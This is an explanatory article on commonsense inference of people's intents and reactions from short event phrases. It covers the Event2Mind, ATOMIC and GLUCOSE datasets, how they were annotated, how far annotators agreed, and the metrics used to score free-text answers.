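# Inferring people's intents and reactions from described everyday events with language models

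## What can be inferred from a short description of an event

Inferring intents and reactions from events is a task in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. A system receives a short description of an event, such as "X drinks coffee in the morning", and has to describe in ordinary words why X probably did it and how X and anyone else involved probably feel afterwards. Rashkin, Sap and colleagues (2018) gave the task its present form in *Event2Mind* and published about 25,000 such descriptions, with answers from paid online workers.

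If X drinks coffee, a likely intent is to stay awake and a likely reaction is that X feels alert. Other people may have no reaction. "X reads Y's diary" is harder because it involves a second person. Y probably feels betrayed, but X's intent and reaction are less certain. Curiosity is the obvious intent, but X could also be a worried parent or a jealous partner, and may feel guilty or relieved depending on what the diary contained.

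### Intent and reaction

Researchers write such descriptions with variables in place of people, as in "PersonX reads PersonY's diary", and call the result an event phrase. PersonX, the subject, is the agent. The others are the people the event affects, including people the phrase doesn't mention, such as the students when PersonX yells at the classroom.

Rashkin and colleagues define an intent as an explanation of why the agent causes a voluntary event, and a reaction as an explanation of how the mental states of the agent and the others change as a result. The intent is a mental precondition of the event and the reaction a mental postcondition. Wanting to stay awake comes before the coffee and accounts for it; feeling alert comes after and results from it. The usual shorthand for the three questions is xIntent (why did the agent do it?), xReact (how does the agent feel afterwards?) and oReact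 (how do the others feel?). Some of the answers that people wrote for *Event2Mind*:

| Event phrase | xIntent | xReact | oReact |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonX starts to yell at PersonY | to express anger; to get PersonY's full attention | mad, frustrated | shocked, humiliated |
| PersonX reports to the police | to catch the criminal | anxious, nervous | sad, angry |
| PersonX drops a hint | to be subtle | sly, secretive | oblivious, grateful |
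| It starts snowing | none | none | calm, cold |

A system can't infer a person's reaction just by copying their intent. In the coffee example, the reaction is more or less what the person intended, but someone who calls the police because they want a criminal caught may still be nervous after the call.

A system has to recognize when an event has no intent behind it. Some events, such as snow falling, have no agent, and others have an agent who did not intend them. *Modeling Naive Psychology of Characters in Simple Commonsense Stories* (Rashkin, Bosselut and colleagues, 2018), a companion project on 15,000 short stories, gives "Alex trips" as an example of an event with no motive. Small changes in who is involved also matter a good deal. PersonX eating their own lunch is unremarkable, but if the lunch belongs to PersonY, the event has a victim.

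### Typical answers

A short description of an event supports a set of likely intents and reactions, several of which can be right at once. After a test, for example, PersonX might feel relieved, stressed or both. The description doesn't establish which of them is true in a particular case. If it says only that Alex drank coffee, Alex may like the taste or may have wanted an excuse to leave the room. No system could infer the actual reason, because the description doesn't contain that information.

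For this reason Rashkin and colleagues treat the output as a probability distribution. Write $e$ for the event phrase, $r$ for the relation (xIntent, xReact or oReact) and $a$ for an answer such as "to stay awake". The system estimates

$$p(a \mid e, r),$$

the probability of that answer given the event and the question. A good system puts most of the probability on answers that many people would give.

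*Event2Mind* calls these intents and reactions "stereotypical", meaning what people in a culture commonly regard as typical. The word does not by itself imply prejudice, though a system that learns the typical case can learn prejudices along with it. Psychologists had already used the word this way, as when Bower (1979) described routines such as visiting a dentist as "cultural stereotypes" that each person acquires along with variations of their own. Liu and Singh (2004), in *ConceptNet*, similarly describe commonsense knowledge in general as default assumptions that can fail in a single case. For example, people who lose their jobs are usually unhappy, but someone who hated the job may be delighted.

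People largely share these defaults when judging whether an event is good or bad. Ding and Riloff (2018), in *Weakly Supervised Induction of Affective Events by Optimizing Semantic Consistency*, asked three people to label 1,500 events drawn at random from personal blogs. The labelers could choose "mixed" for events that some people would welcome and others would not, but only one event ended up with that label. Agreeing that an event is bad requires much less than agreeing on why someone did it or which feeling follows, so this result is something like an upper limit on agreement about intents and reactions. Many psychologists also hold that an emotion depends on appraisal, the person's own evaluation of the event, which a five-word phrase doesn't include.

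An answer can therefore be correct by the standard of the task and wrong about the person.

### Entailment and false belief

Textual entailment is an older task that resembles inferring intents and reactions, but it concerns what a sentence guarantees. If X drinks coffee in the morning, then X must drink something in the morning. It does not follow that X wants to stay awake, since the coffee might be decaffeinated. In practice, entailment datasets also accept conclusions that a reader would consider nearly certain, but a probable motive does not meet that standard either, and Rashkin and colleagues place their task outside the existing entailment benchmarks. An entailment system also usually receives two sentences and classifies the pair, whereas here the system has to write the second sentence itself.

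False-belief tests, which developmental psychologists devised for children, test whether someone can keep track of what other people know. In one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The child is asked where Sally will look when she comes back. The answer is the basket, because Sally didn't see Anne move the marble. Knowing how people typically feel doesn't help. Event phrases rarely require this kind of tracking, though the diary example comes close. Y can feel betrayed only after finding out, and the phrase doesn't mention that Y ever does. People who give the usual answer assume that Y does. A system could predict typical reactions well and still lose track of who has seen what, or the reverse, so a score on one test is poor evidence about the other.

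### What a system would do with the answers

The most obvious use of these inferences is in conversation. In an example from *Acquiring Knowledge of Affective Events from Blogs using Label Propagation* (Ding and Riloff, 2016), Mary tells John that she has just been laid off, and John offers sympathy although she has not named a feeling. A program that looks for emotional words can tell that "I had an awful day" is negative. As Liu and Singh point out, it can't detect the emotion in "I got fired today" because no single word in that sentence is sad. A dialogue system that infers the likely reaction can respond to the event itself.

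In a story, inferences about one event have to connect to inferences about the next. Rashkin and colleagues built a corpus of 15,000 stories that records, line by line, each character's motivations before an event and emotions after it, so a character's annoyance at one event can explain what they do next. The corpus also covers characters the sentence doesn't mention. When an instructor throws a chair, for example, the players are probably afraid. *Event2Mind* also proposes that advertising systems anticipate distress after a mass shooting and take down gun advertisements. In 2018, such applications were mostly hopes.

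### Earlier work

The idea that ordinary people have a working theory of each other's minds goes back at least to the psychologist Fritz Heider. *The Discovery of Common-Sense Psychology* quotes a 1958 passage in which he compared this theory to the rough physics people use when they catch a ball or lift a box. He called it "naive psychology," meaning the principles that shape people's picture of the social world and guide their reactions to it. He thought psychologists had to study these principles whether or not they were valid. In the modern task, human answers likewise record what people would infer about PersonX, without being checked against a real PersonX.

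In the mid-1970s the computer scientist Roger Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson tried to put such knowledge into programs by hand. Their main device was the script, a standard sequence of actions for a familiar situation. The restaurant script in Schank's *Using Knowledge to Understand* lists the roles (customer, waitress, chef, cashier) and four scenes from entering to leaving. It also gives a reason for the visit, which includes both an intent, to get food, and a reaction, less hunger and more pleasure. Given a story in which John enters a restaurant and orders a hamburger, a program with the script can infer that he sat down. *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (Schank and Abelson, 1975) describes SAM, a program that used scripts to understand text about such mundane situations.

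Readers can understand many stories for which they have no script. In Schank's example, John wants to become chief supervisor at the plant and goes to get some arsenic. Readers see at once what he intends, but since nobody has a script for this, they must recognise a general goal, power, and a plan that might achieve it. Schank and Abelson added plans and goals to handle such cases. They conceded in *Plans* that no one could write a script for every possible story, a coverage problem that hand-written knowledge still has.

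Schank proposed that about eleven primitive actions, such as transferring possession or moving from place to place, underlie all descriptions of events, but his list may have covered the wrong things. *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (Balogh, 2026) tested the list on 2,000 events from ATOMIC, a 2019 collection of 877,000 if-then statements about everyday life, and found that it accounted for 10% of them. Changes in what people want and feel were far more common. These results need some discounting, because ATOMIC's questions are largely about wants, feelings and character, and because Balogh's conversion program put 76.9% of the changes into a generic class.

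Ding and Riloff took a different approach to coverage and extracted events from text. Their 2016 system took 872,805 blog posts and reduced each event to an agent, a verb and an object. A classifier then picked out sentences that were clearly happy or unhappy, and an algorithm spread those scores through a graph linking events to the sentences around them and to other events in the same post. "I see sunset" was rated positive because it often appears alongside happy sentences and events. Human judges agreed with the system on 90% of its 100 most confident events and on 82.8% of the top 460. Among its errors, the system counted "we have weather" as a happy event because bloggers write "we have nice weather". The 2018 version collected more than 175,000 good and bad events. Both versions inferred only whether an event was good or bad from the blogger's point of view, and did not identify motives,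 specific feelings or anything about other people.

ConceptNet, a network of words and short phrases connected by labelled links, came closer in form. Liu and Singh built their version from some 700,000 sentences that over 14,000 volunteers had entered on a website, often by completing prompts such as "The effect of eating food is ...". Of its 1.6 million links, 34,000 (about 2%) concerned motivations and desires, for example that people play games to compete. The later version described in *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) had over 21 million links and a core set of 36 relations, including MotivatedByGoal, CausesDesire and Causes. This growth is less relevant here than the total suggests, because 18.1 million of the links came from the dictionary Wiktionary.

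Rashkin and colleagues checked whether ConceptNet already covered the events in *Event2Mind* and found 25% of them. Only 12% of the events had a link of any of the six types they chose as resembling intent or reaction. The content of those links overlapped with their annotators' answers for 3% of events on intents and less than 1% on reactions. These last figures probably exaggerate the gap, because the researchers counted only shared single words, so "get energy" and "wake up" count as unrelated. Some of the six relations, such as HasSubevent, are also loose stand-ins for an intent, and the paper does not name the version of ConceptNet used. The 25% is stronger evidence that ConceptNet lacked most everyday events, because it doesn't depend on how anyone worded the answers.

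### Language models and how they learn

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next word of a text, given the words so far. (Strictly it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) To write, it picks a probable word, adds it to the text and repeats. The same mechanism yields the distribution over answers described above. If an answer $a$ consists of the words $w_1, \dots, w_n$, then

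$$p(a \mid e, r) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(w_t \mid e, r, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}).$$

In the coffee example, the probability of "to stay awake" is the probability that the answer begins with "to", times the probability that "stay" follows "to", times the probability that "awake" follows "to stay". Most models also multiply by the probability that the answer stops there.

These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the many numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the model is trained to predict the next word across an enormous body of ordinary text, which nobody has to label. It learns a lot about coffee and wakefulness this way because people write about both. But people leave commonsense knowledge out of what they write because they assume everyone has it, as Liu and Singh described long before such models existed. This is one argument for paying people to write that knowledge down.

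Fine-tuning continues training a pretrained model on examples of a single task, which changes the model's parameters. Here the examples are event phrases paired with the intents and reactions people wrote for them. Few-shot prompting leaves the parameters unchanged. The user puts a few worked examples in the model's input, followed by a new event, and the model continues the pattern.

A fair test needs events whose answers the model has not already been given, because otherwise it could succeed by memory. Researchers therefore hold out a test set before training. Rashkin and colleagues randomly split their 24,716 events into 80% for training, 10% for development (choosing between versions of the model) and 10% for the final test. An event counts as unseen if its phrase is absent from the training examples, even if a similar phrase is present. For example, "PersonX drinks a cup of coffee"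 may be in the training set while "PersonX drinks coffee in the morning" is in the test set. The text used to pretrain a model also very likely covers both.

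## Collecting events and annotating intents and reactions

Both the training examples and the test answers come from paid workers who read event phrases and wrote down what they inferred, so the choice of phrases and the wording of the questions affect every later result. Event2Mind used a fairly simple procedure. ATOMIC kept most of it and asked more questions, while two other projects put the events back into stories.

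### From running text to event phrases

Rashkin and colleagues drew their events from four sources. More than half came from ROC Stories, a collection of five-sentence stories that online workers wrote about everyday life. The rest came from blog posts in the Spinn3r corpus, short grammatical fragments of English books in Google's Syntactic N-grams, and the verb idioms in Wiktionary.

A parser (a program that works out the grammar of a sentence) found the verb phrases in the stories, blogs and books. The researchers kept phrases that appeared at least five times in the stories or 100 times in the blogs, along with the 10,000 most frequent phrases in the book n-grams. Each phrase also needed two to four words, not counting function words, people or blanks, so that it was general enough to recur but concrete enough to ask about. The researchers added the idioms because their meaning often doesn't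 follow from the separate words.

After replacing people with variables, they kept other parts of a phrase only if those parts often occurred with that verb. "PersonX eats pasta for dinner" was common enough to keep, while phrases with rarer foods became "PersonX eats ___ for dinner". About 22% of the final events contain a blank. A blank lets one annotation cover many events, but it can hide the most important detail. For example, "PersonX loses ___" would cover losing an umbrella and losing a parent.

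Replacing names with variables can also make it unclear whether two mentions in a phrase refer to the same person. For example, PersonX might punch PersonY's lights out but is unlikely to punch their own. Before the main annotation, three workers picked the plausible versions of each such event. This step removed 8,406 of 17,806 events.

### The questions

Each remaining event went to three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who earned ten cents per event. The form asked them, in this order:

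1. Does this event make sense enough to answer the other questions, or does it have too many meanings? A worker who answered "no" skipped the rest.
2. Does PersonX willingly cause this event? If so, why? The worker completed the sentence "PersonX wants to ..." with up to three reasons, trying not to reuse words from the event.
3. How does PersonX typically feel after the event? Every worker who had accepted the event gave at least one reaction and could give three.
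4. Does this event affect people other than PersonX, including people the phrase doesn't mention? If so, how do they typically feel afterwards? Again, up to three answers.

For the few events with "it" as the subject, such as "It rains all day", workers said only whether the event made sense and how other people typically feel afterward.

Asking workers not to reuse words discourages empty answers, such as "PersonX drinks coffee because they want coffee." The word "willingly" is less clear. Someone who pays a parking fine does so deliberately but reluctantly, and each worker has to decide whether that counts as willing because the form doesn't specify.

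Workers accepted 91% of the events as making sense. They judged that the agent willingly causes 86% of events and that 26% involve other people. The final corpus has 24,716 events and 57,094 annotations, each being one worker's answers about one event. That is about 2.3 annotations per event, presumably because some workers rejected the event and the researchers removed others for disagreeing too often. Intents average 3.4 words and reactions 1.5.

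The workers rarely chose the same words for an intent. Rashkin and colleagues report on their conference poster that the corpus has 33,373 different intents, which is more than the number of events, and 19,083 different reactions. They also present the corpus as a graph in which two events are connected if someone gave the same answer for both.

### How far the annotators agreed

Two people who answer yes-or-no questions will sometimes agree by luck, and they will agree often if nearly every answer is "yes". Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two annotators agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

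$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance. The chance level depends on how often each annotator gives each answer.

For the question of whether PersonX willingly causes the event, Rashkin and colleagues report a kappa of 0.48. Suppose two annotators each answer "yes" 86% of the time. If their answers were unrelated, both would say "yes" in 0.86 × 0.86 = 74% of cases and both would say "no" in 0.14 × 0.14 = 2%, so chance agreement is about 76%. Rearranging the formula gives

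$$p_o = p_e + \kappa(1 - p_e) = 0.759 + 0.48 \times 0.241 \approx 0.87.$$

The annotators would agree on about 87% of events. They would disagree roughly half as often as two people answering at random in the same proportions.

Most of that agreement concerns events that are obviously deliberate. On the same assumption, when one annotator says that an event was not willingly caused, a second annotator agrees only about 55% of the time. Results are similar for the question about other people. With 26% "yes" answers and a kappa of 0.41, raw agreement is about 77%, and a second annotator agrees with a "yes" about 56% of the time.

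Chance agreement depends on how common each answer is, so the same raw agreement can produce very different kappas. In *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) describe two vets who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and agreed on whether 53 of them (88%) were fit for breeding. Kappa was only 0.18 because nearly all the dogs passed. When the researchers altered the data to make passes and failures about equally common, but kept the 53 agreements, kappa rose to 0.77. They also warn that the cut-offs for labels such as "good" or "fair" are somewhat arbitrary. The same caution applies to "moderate", the usual description of agreement in Event2Mind.

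Average kappa across the multiple-choice questions varied by source:

| Source | Events | Different verbs | Average kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROC Stories | 13,627 | 639 | 0.57 |
| Google n-grams | 7,066 | 789 | 0.39 |
| Blogs (Spinn3r) | 2,130 | 388 | 0.41 |
| Wiktionary idioms | 1,916 | 442 | 0.42 |
| All, without duplicates | 24,716 | 1,333 | 0.45 |

Phrases from the stories may be easier to picture, since their writers set out to describe ordinary life. Differences in the share of "yes" answers could also explain part of the gap, because they would change kappa even if the annotators were equally careful with every source.

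### Can both annotators be right?

Rashkin and colleagues argue that this level of agreement is acceptable because several answers can be right at once. For example, a person can feel both relieved and stressed after a test.

This is a good defence of the free-text answers, since "relieved" and "stressed" are compatible. It works less well for the multiple-choice questions, the only ones for which the kappas measure agreement, because "PersonX did this willingly" and "PersonX did not" contradict each other if they concern the same event.

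The defence still partly holds, because a phrase can describe many possible events. Given "PersonX falls asleep on the couch", one worker may picture a planned nap and another someone who nodded off during a film, and each would be right about the event they pictured. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) argues that annotators rarely receive context, and that the assumptions they make instead may be an overlooked source of meaningful disagreement. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) makes the same point about textual entailment, where two annotators can imagine different situations for the same pair of sentences and reach different but reasonable judgments.

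Some disagreement is error, though. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) reports an inference task on which workers disagreed a great deal, although usually only one label was correct. We also can't tell why people disagreed from the spread of answers alone. According to *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022), the same split can occur when everyone makes the same uncertain inference or when different people make different definite inferences.

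Researchers can tell these cases apart by asking annotators for reasons. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labelled 500 entailment items and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, producing 1,933 label-explanation pairs. Two months later, the same four people judged the pooled pairs blind, as *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) recounts. An annotator who rejects their own earlier explanation has probably made a mistake. If the others accept an explanation for a label they did not choose, the item probably has more than one reasonable reading.

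Event2Mind did not ask workers to explain a "no" answer, so nobody can sort its disagreements by the workers' reasons. These disagreements also carry over into the free-text answers. The researchers recorded a blank intent as "none", so when workers disagree, the same event can have both "none" and a good motive as answers.

### ATOMIC

*ATOMIC* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2018; conference version 2019) kept most of this procedure. Its events came from the same kinds of sources and again included variables and blanks. *ATOMIC* has slightly fewer events (24,313) but is much larger overall because it covers nine relations for each event instead of three.

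They group the relations by what the answer describes. An answer can be a mental state, another event or a persona, meaning how people would describe the agent. The paper's examples for "PersonX calls the police" cover seven of the nine:

| Kind of answer | Relation | What it asks | "PersonX calls the police" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental state | xIntent | Why did PersonX do it? | to report a crime |
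| Mental state | xReact | How does PersonX feel afterwards? | (no example given) |
| Mental state | oReact | How do others feel afterwards? | worried |
| Event | xNeed | What did PersonX need to do first? | dial 911 |
| Event | xWant | What does PersonX want to do next? | explain everything to the police |
| Event | xEffect | What happens to PersonX? | starts to panic |
| Event | oWant | What do others want to do next? | dispatch some officers |
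| Event | oEffect | What happens to others? | (no example given) |
| Persona | xAttr | How would people describe PersonX? | lawful, responsible |

The paper's entry for "PersonX pays PersonY a compliment" gives examples of the two relations not otherwise illustrated here: PersonX feels good (xReact) and PersonY smiles (oEffect).

The relations can also be sorted by time and cause. Intents and needs come before the event and help bring it about, while reactions, wants and effects follow from it. An attribute such as "lawful" is neither a cause nor an effect. This ordering separates xIntent from xWant. Both are things PersonX wants, but before making the call PersonX wanted to report a crime, and afterwards PersonX wants to explain everything. The paper also distinguishes things people choose, such as wants, from things that happen to them, such as reactions.

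Sap and colleagues split the work into four tasks: intents and reactions, needs and wants, effects, and attributes. For each relation, up to three workers gave as many as four answers. If a relation might not apply, workers first answered whether it did. The resulting ATOMIC dataset contains 877,108 statements, of which 521,334 are about other events, 143,176 are about personas and 212,598 (about a quarter) are about mental states, meaning intents and reactions.

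To check quality, Sap and colleagues showed the answers for 100 events to other workers, five per event, and asked them to select every answer that seemed valid. On average, they accepted 86.2% of the answers. The acceptance rate was highest for the agent's reactions, at 95.2%, compared with 91.4% for intents and 86.1% for others' reactions. It was lowest for attributes, at 78.4%.

Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020), in *COMET-ATOMIC 2020*, repeated the check on 3,000 randomly chosen ATOMIC statements. Three workers rated each statement, and the majority decided. A statement passed if it was rated always, often, sometimes or likely true, and 88.5% did. The rates were 89.9% for intents, 91.3% for the agent's reactions and 87.7% for others' reactions. The rate for attributes rose to 91.0%, perhaps because "sometimes true" is an easy standard to meet when describing someone's character.

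Both checks suggest that roughly nine in ten of the statements about mental states are plausible, but accepting an answer is much easier than producing one. Someone may accept "to be civilized" (an actual answer in Event2Mind) as a reason for going to the police, even if they would never have thought of it. A high acceptance rate therefore doesn't establish that an answer is typical, or that the list includes the most likely one. Even though they only had to judge answers, the raters of Hwang and colleagues agreed only moderately across all the collections they checked, with a kappa of 0.46 on a version of the measure for more than two raters.

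Hwang and colleagues also extended ATOMIC to 1.33 million statements in 23 relations. Most of the additions concern things other than intents and reactions, such as what people use objects for and what might prevent an event (an allergy, for instance, could stop PersonX from adopting a cat). Statements about intents and reactions increased only from about 213,000 to 221,000, so the extended version differs little from the original for this task.

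### Free text or fixed categories

Event2Mind and ATOMIC both let workers answer in their own words. Sap and colleagues prefer this to a long list of categories because workers need time to learn the list, which slows them down and limits how many events they can cover, and because any list is likely to leave out much of what people would want to say.

The main alternative is the story corpus that Rashkin and colleagues describe in *Modeling Naive Psychology of Characters in Simple Commonsense Stories*. Its annotators wrote free text and also chose from fixed lists. For motives, they chose among the psychologist Abraham Maslow's five broad needs, from physiological needs to spiritual growth, and Steven Reiss's 19 narrower motives, such as food, rest and family. For emotions, they rated Robert Plutchik's eight basic emotions: joy, trust, fear, surprise, sadness, disgust, anger and anticipation.

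Workers first identified a story's characters and the lines that mention them. Four workers then voted on whether a character acts deliberately in a given line, and four on whether the character has an emotional reaction to it. Lines that received at least two of the four votes moved to the final stage. There, three workers read the line together with the earlier part of the story, described the character's motive or emotion in their own words and chose the categories that fitted best. In one story, the narrator's cousin turns out to be a slob. An annotator wrote that the narrator wanted "to have company" and categorized this as love and family. The narrator's reaction, "annoyed", was categorized as sadness, disgust and anger.

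Interpreting an event within a story takes much less guesswork than interpreting a bare phrase. In a story about a man whose flight is cancelled, a model given only the current line predicted the same emotions for the man, his wife and the pilot. When it was also given the earlier lines about each character, it correctly predicted that the pilot would have no reaction and that the couple would be sad.

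Categories make it possible to measure agreement on which motive or emotion applies, something the Event2Mind kappas don't cover. For each category, the researchers compared whether pairs of annotators had selected it:

| Categories | Raw agreement | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Maslow (5 needs) | 77% | 0.30–0.31 |
| Reiss (19 motives) | 91% | 0.24 |
| Plutchik (8 emotions) | 70–71% | 0.32 |

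Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement. The Reiss row has the highest raw agreement but the lowest alpha because each of the 19 motives rarely applies, so most of the agreement is about which motives are absent.

These alphas look poor partly because they treat every mismatch as equally bad, while the annotators mostly confused neighbouring categories, such as joy with trust, anger with disgust, or mental relaxation with physical rest. The measures also don't suit tasks where annotators can choose several categories at once, or where motives are nested inside broader needs. *Measuring agreement among several raters* proposes a kappa for that situation, though high chance agreement can still lower its value within a single category.

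Such near misses support the view that people can word or classify a reaction differently without really disagreeing. Event2Mind offers weaker evidence for this, because none of its published agreement scores are based on comparing one reaction with another.

Annotating with categories takes time and loses detail. Annotators had to complete a tutorial on the theories of motivation. A story with categories cost about $4, against $1 for free text from two workers, so the researchers paid for categories on only 5,000 of their 15,000 stories. In the example of "annoyed", someone who sees only the three categories can't recover the word.

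Converting free text into categories afterwards would be cheaper, but a simple classifier did this only moderately well. Its F1 scores, which combine the share of its chosen categories that were right with the share of the right categories it found, were 65 out of 100 for Maslow's needs, 53 for Plutchik's emotions and 49 for Reiss's motives. A stronger model might do better, but disagreement among the annotators would still limit its score.

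### Causal explanations in a story

ATOMIC's answers for an event can each be plausible without fitting together. Mostafazadeh, Kalyanpur and colleagues (2020), in *GLUCOSE*, give the example "PersonX arrives the next day". ATOMIC lists two intents, to go on vacation and to attend a reunion, and two effects, getting time to relax and meeting some friends. A reader can easily match them up, but ATOMIC doesn't record which effect goes with which intent. This is hard to avoid when the tasks are separate, because the workers who supplied the effects filled out a different form from those who supplied the intents.

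GLUCOSE addresses the problem by having the same worker answer every question about one sentence in a particular story. The stories are again from ROC Stories, limited to those with vocabulary suitable for children aged five to eight. Five of the ten questions are about what led to the event in the sentence, and five are about what resulted from it. They cover events, locations, possessions and other attributes as well as mental states. Only two closely match intents and reactions: which emotion or basic drive motivated the event, and which emotion it caused.

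Each answer has two parts, a specific statement about the story and a general rule. In one story, a car turns in front of Gage while he is riding his bike, and he swerves. The specific statement of his motive is that he wants safety, which causes or enables him to turn his bike. The general rule is that someone who wants safety moves away from something dangerous. Workers built both parts from templates with slots for subject, verb and object. For motives, they could use only the verbs "feel", "want" and "like".

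The specific statement keeps the context that ATOMIC loses, and the general rule can apply to new events. Templates also make answers easier to compare than free text, but they suit some motives better than others. "Gage wants safety" fits easily. In Event2Mind, one intent that workers gave for dropping a hint was to communicate something without being rude, which would be awkward to fit into the same slots.

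Story context can also reduce how much annotators need to infer, since they may only need to connect two things the story already mentions. Mostafazadeh and colleagues checked 100 specific statements about causes and 100 about resulting events. In about two thirds of them, at least one annotator had added something that was not in the story. Making a link between two stated events explicit is still useful, but it differs from inferring a motive from a five-word event description.

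GLUCOSE workers had to score at least 90% on a ten-question qualification test, and an expert then reviewed their work. An average submission took nearly nine minutes and paid $1.60. The 371 workers averaged about 131 submissions each, so the total comes to roughly $78,000, for sentences from 4,881 stories. Paying three workers ten cents each for every Event2Mind event would cost about $7,400. GLUCOSE has far more annotations per sentence, around 670,000 statements and rules in all, but most of them concern things other than intents and reactions.

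Mostafazadeh and colleagues wanted their test set to contain unambiguous cases with clear gold answers, so they kept an item only if three highly rated workers had all answered it and their specific statements were almost identical in wording. This makes a model's answers easier to score, but it also excludes events like PersonX's test, which leaves them relieved or stressed, because careful people give different and equally good answers for such events.

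## Scoring answers written in free text

Anyone who scores free-text answers has to decide whether "to wake up" is correct when the annotator wrote "to stay awake". The usual measures give such answers different scores, so the same model can score well on one measure and poorly on another.

Suppose annotators gave two intents for the event "PersonX drinks coffee in the morning": "to stay awake" and "to have energy". A model lists its ten most probable intents: to wake up, to be awake, to have energy, to be alert, to feel better, to get caffeine, to enjoy the taste, to warm up, to be on time, to fall asleep. This list and the probabilities below are invented. Most people would accept the first eight intents.

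### Cross-entropy and perplexity

Cross-entropy measures how improbable the gold answer was according to the model. For a gold answer with words $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the average per word is

$$H = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p(w_t \mid e, r, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}),$$

and perplexity is $e^H$. Lower is better for both. Suppose the model gives "to" a probability of 0.9, then "stay" 0.02, then "awake" 0.5. Cross-entropy is (0.11 + 3.91 + 0.69) / 3 = 1.57 and perplexity is 4.8, about what it would be if the model were choosing among five equally likely words each time.

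This calculation doesn't use any text the model generates. Probability the model puts on "to wake up" can't also go to "to stay awake", so a sensible preference for different wording makes the score worse. Even a perfect model can't reach zero if people word their answers differently.

Perplexity also depends on how researchers prepare the text. Rashkin and colleagues removed the opening "to" from every intent. In the example, this removes the easiest word to predict and raises perplexity from 4.8 to 10, although the model is no worse at inferring motives. Differences in vocabulary also make perplexities hard to compare. In *COMET*, Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned a language model on ATOMIC, but because of these differences they could not compare its perplexity with that of earlier ATOMIC models.

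### Recall at 10

Recall at 10 is how often the gold answer is among the model's ten most probable answers. In the coffee example, the list includes "to have energy" but not "to stay awake", so recall is 50%. "To wake up" gets no credit because no annotator wrote it. Event2Mind has only about 2.3 annotations per event, so this must happen often.

Recall also doesn't depend on the rest of the list. If the model had listed "to have energy" and nine absurd motives, its recall would still be 50%.

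### BLEU and METEOR

BLEU comes from machine translation and gives partial credit for shared wording. The version most relevant here, BLEU-2, is

$$\text{BLEU-2} = B\sqrt{p_1 p_2},$$

where $p_1$ is the share of the answer's words that also occur in a gold answer, $p_2$ is the same share for pairs of adjacent words, and $B$ is a penalty for answers that are too short (here there is none, so $B = 1$).

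"To wake up" shares one of its three words with "to stay awake" and neither of its two word pairs. That would make the score zero, so researchers usually replace a count of zero with a small number. With 0.1, the score is √(1/3 × 0.05) = 0.13. "To stay asleep" means the opposite of "to stay awake", but it shares two of its three words and one of its two word pairs, so it scores √(2/3 × 1/2) = 0.58, more than four times as high.

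METEOR is meant to fix this by also matching word stems and synonyms. It can match "wake" with "awake", so two of the three words in "to wake up" now match. But METEOR also penalizes matches that are not next to each other in both answers. With its original settings, the wrong answer, "to stay asleep", still scores higher (0.63) than "to wake up" (0.33).

BLEU can disagree with human judgments. Sap and colleagues, who warn that BLEU misses rewordings, averaged BLEU-2 over ten answers per event and also asked people which answers were valid. Of their four neural models, the one with the highest BLEU for intents (8.7 out of 100) had the lowest share of answers that people accepted (51.7%). People accepted 61.3% of the intents from a model with a BLEU of 7.9. Using BLEU to compare relations is just as unreliable. The model with the best BLEU for intents scored 18.2 on what PersonX needed to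 do beforehand and only 5.4 on PersonX's reactions, yet people accepted more of the reactions (64% against 49%). Reactions are often a single word, so partial overlap is almost impossible.

### Precision at 10

Human judges can recognise that "to wake up" is a good answer even if no annotator wrote it. To measure precision at 10, Rashkin and colleagues showed five workers the ten most probable answers for each of 100 events and asked them to select all that made sense. If every judge accepts only the first eight of the ten intents for the coffee event, precision is 80%.

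The catch is that the model has to produce ten answers even if the event has only two or three likely ones. Bosselut and colleagues had people judge the same COMET model with lists of different lengths:

| Answers per event | xIntent | xReact | oReact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.6% | 92.2% | 69.8% |
| 2 | 73.8% | 85.8% | 54.2% |
| 5 | 63.6% | 78.6% | 45.4% |
| 10 | 68.3% | 76.2% | 37.7% |

When the model gives a single answer, it scores within about three points of the human-written answers on intents and the agent's reactions. It looks far worse when it has to give ten, but the annotators could stop when they ran out of ideas.

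Precision can also overstate how well a model does. A model could score 100% by listing ten versions of the same motive, such as "to wake up", "to be awake" and "to be more awake". An acceptable answer also doesn't have to be typical, as the ATOMIC quality checks suggested. *LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA* (2026) separates acceptability from typicality by asking annotators whether they personally believe an answer is valid and, separately, whether most adults would agree.

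### When the right answer is "none"

A model can predict "none" like any other answer. Since only 26% of Event2Mind events involve other people, "none" is the gold answer for others' reactions about 74% of the time. A system could match most of these gold answers by including "none" in every list of predictions, without reading the event.

This explains much of the gap in recall at 10 on the test set, which was 66% to 69% for others' reactions but only 37% to 44% for the agent's, even though others' reactions ought to be harder to infer. Workers had to give at least one reaction for the agent, so answering "none" helps little there. Rashkin and colleagues give the same explanation. The explanation also fits the scores of their eight models, which were all within three points of each other on others' reactions but ranged from 31% to 43% on intents.

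The share of "none" depends on how the answers are counted. If a worker gave several answers, the researchers turned each combination into a separate training example. Two intents, two agent reactions and "none" for others make 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 examples, while three reactions for others instead of "none" make 12, so events that affect other people count for more. If the test set follows the same rule and the workers' answers are otherwise similar, "none" would make up between 49% of the gold answers (if workers always gave three reactions for others) and 74% (if they always gave one). The models' 66% to 69% is within that range, so it is weak evidence that they could infer anything about other people.

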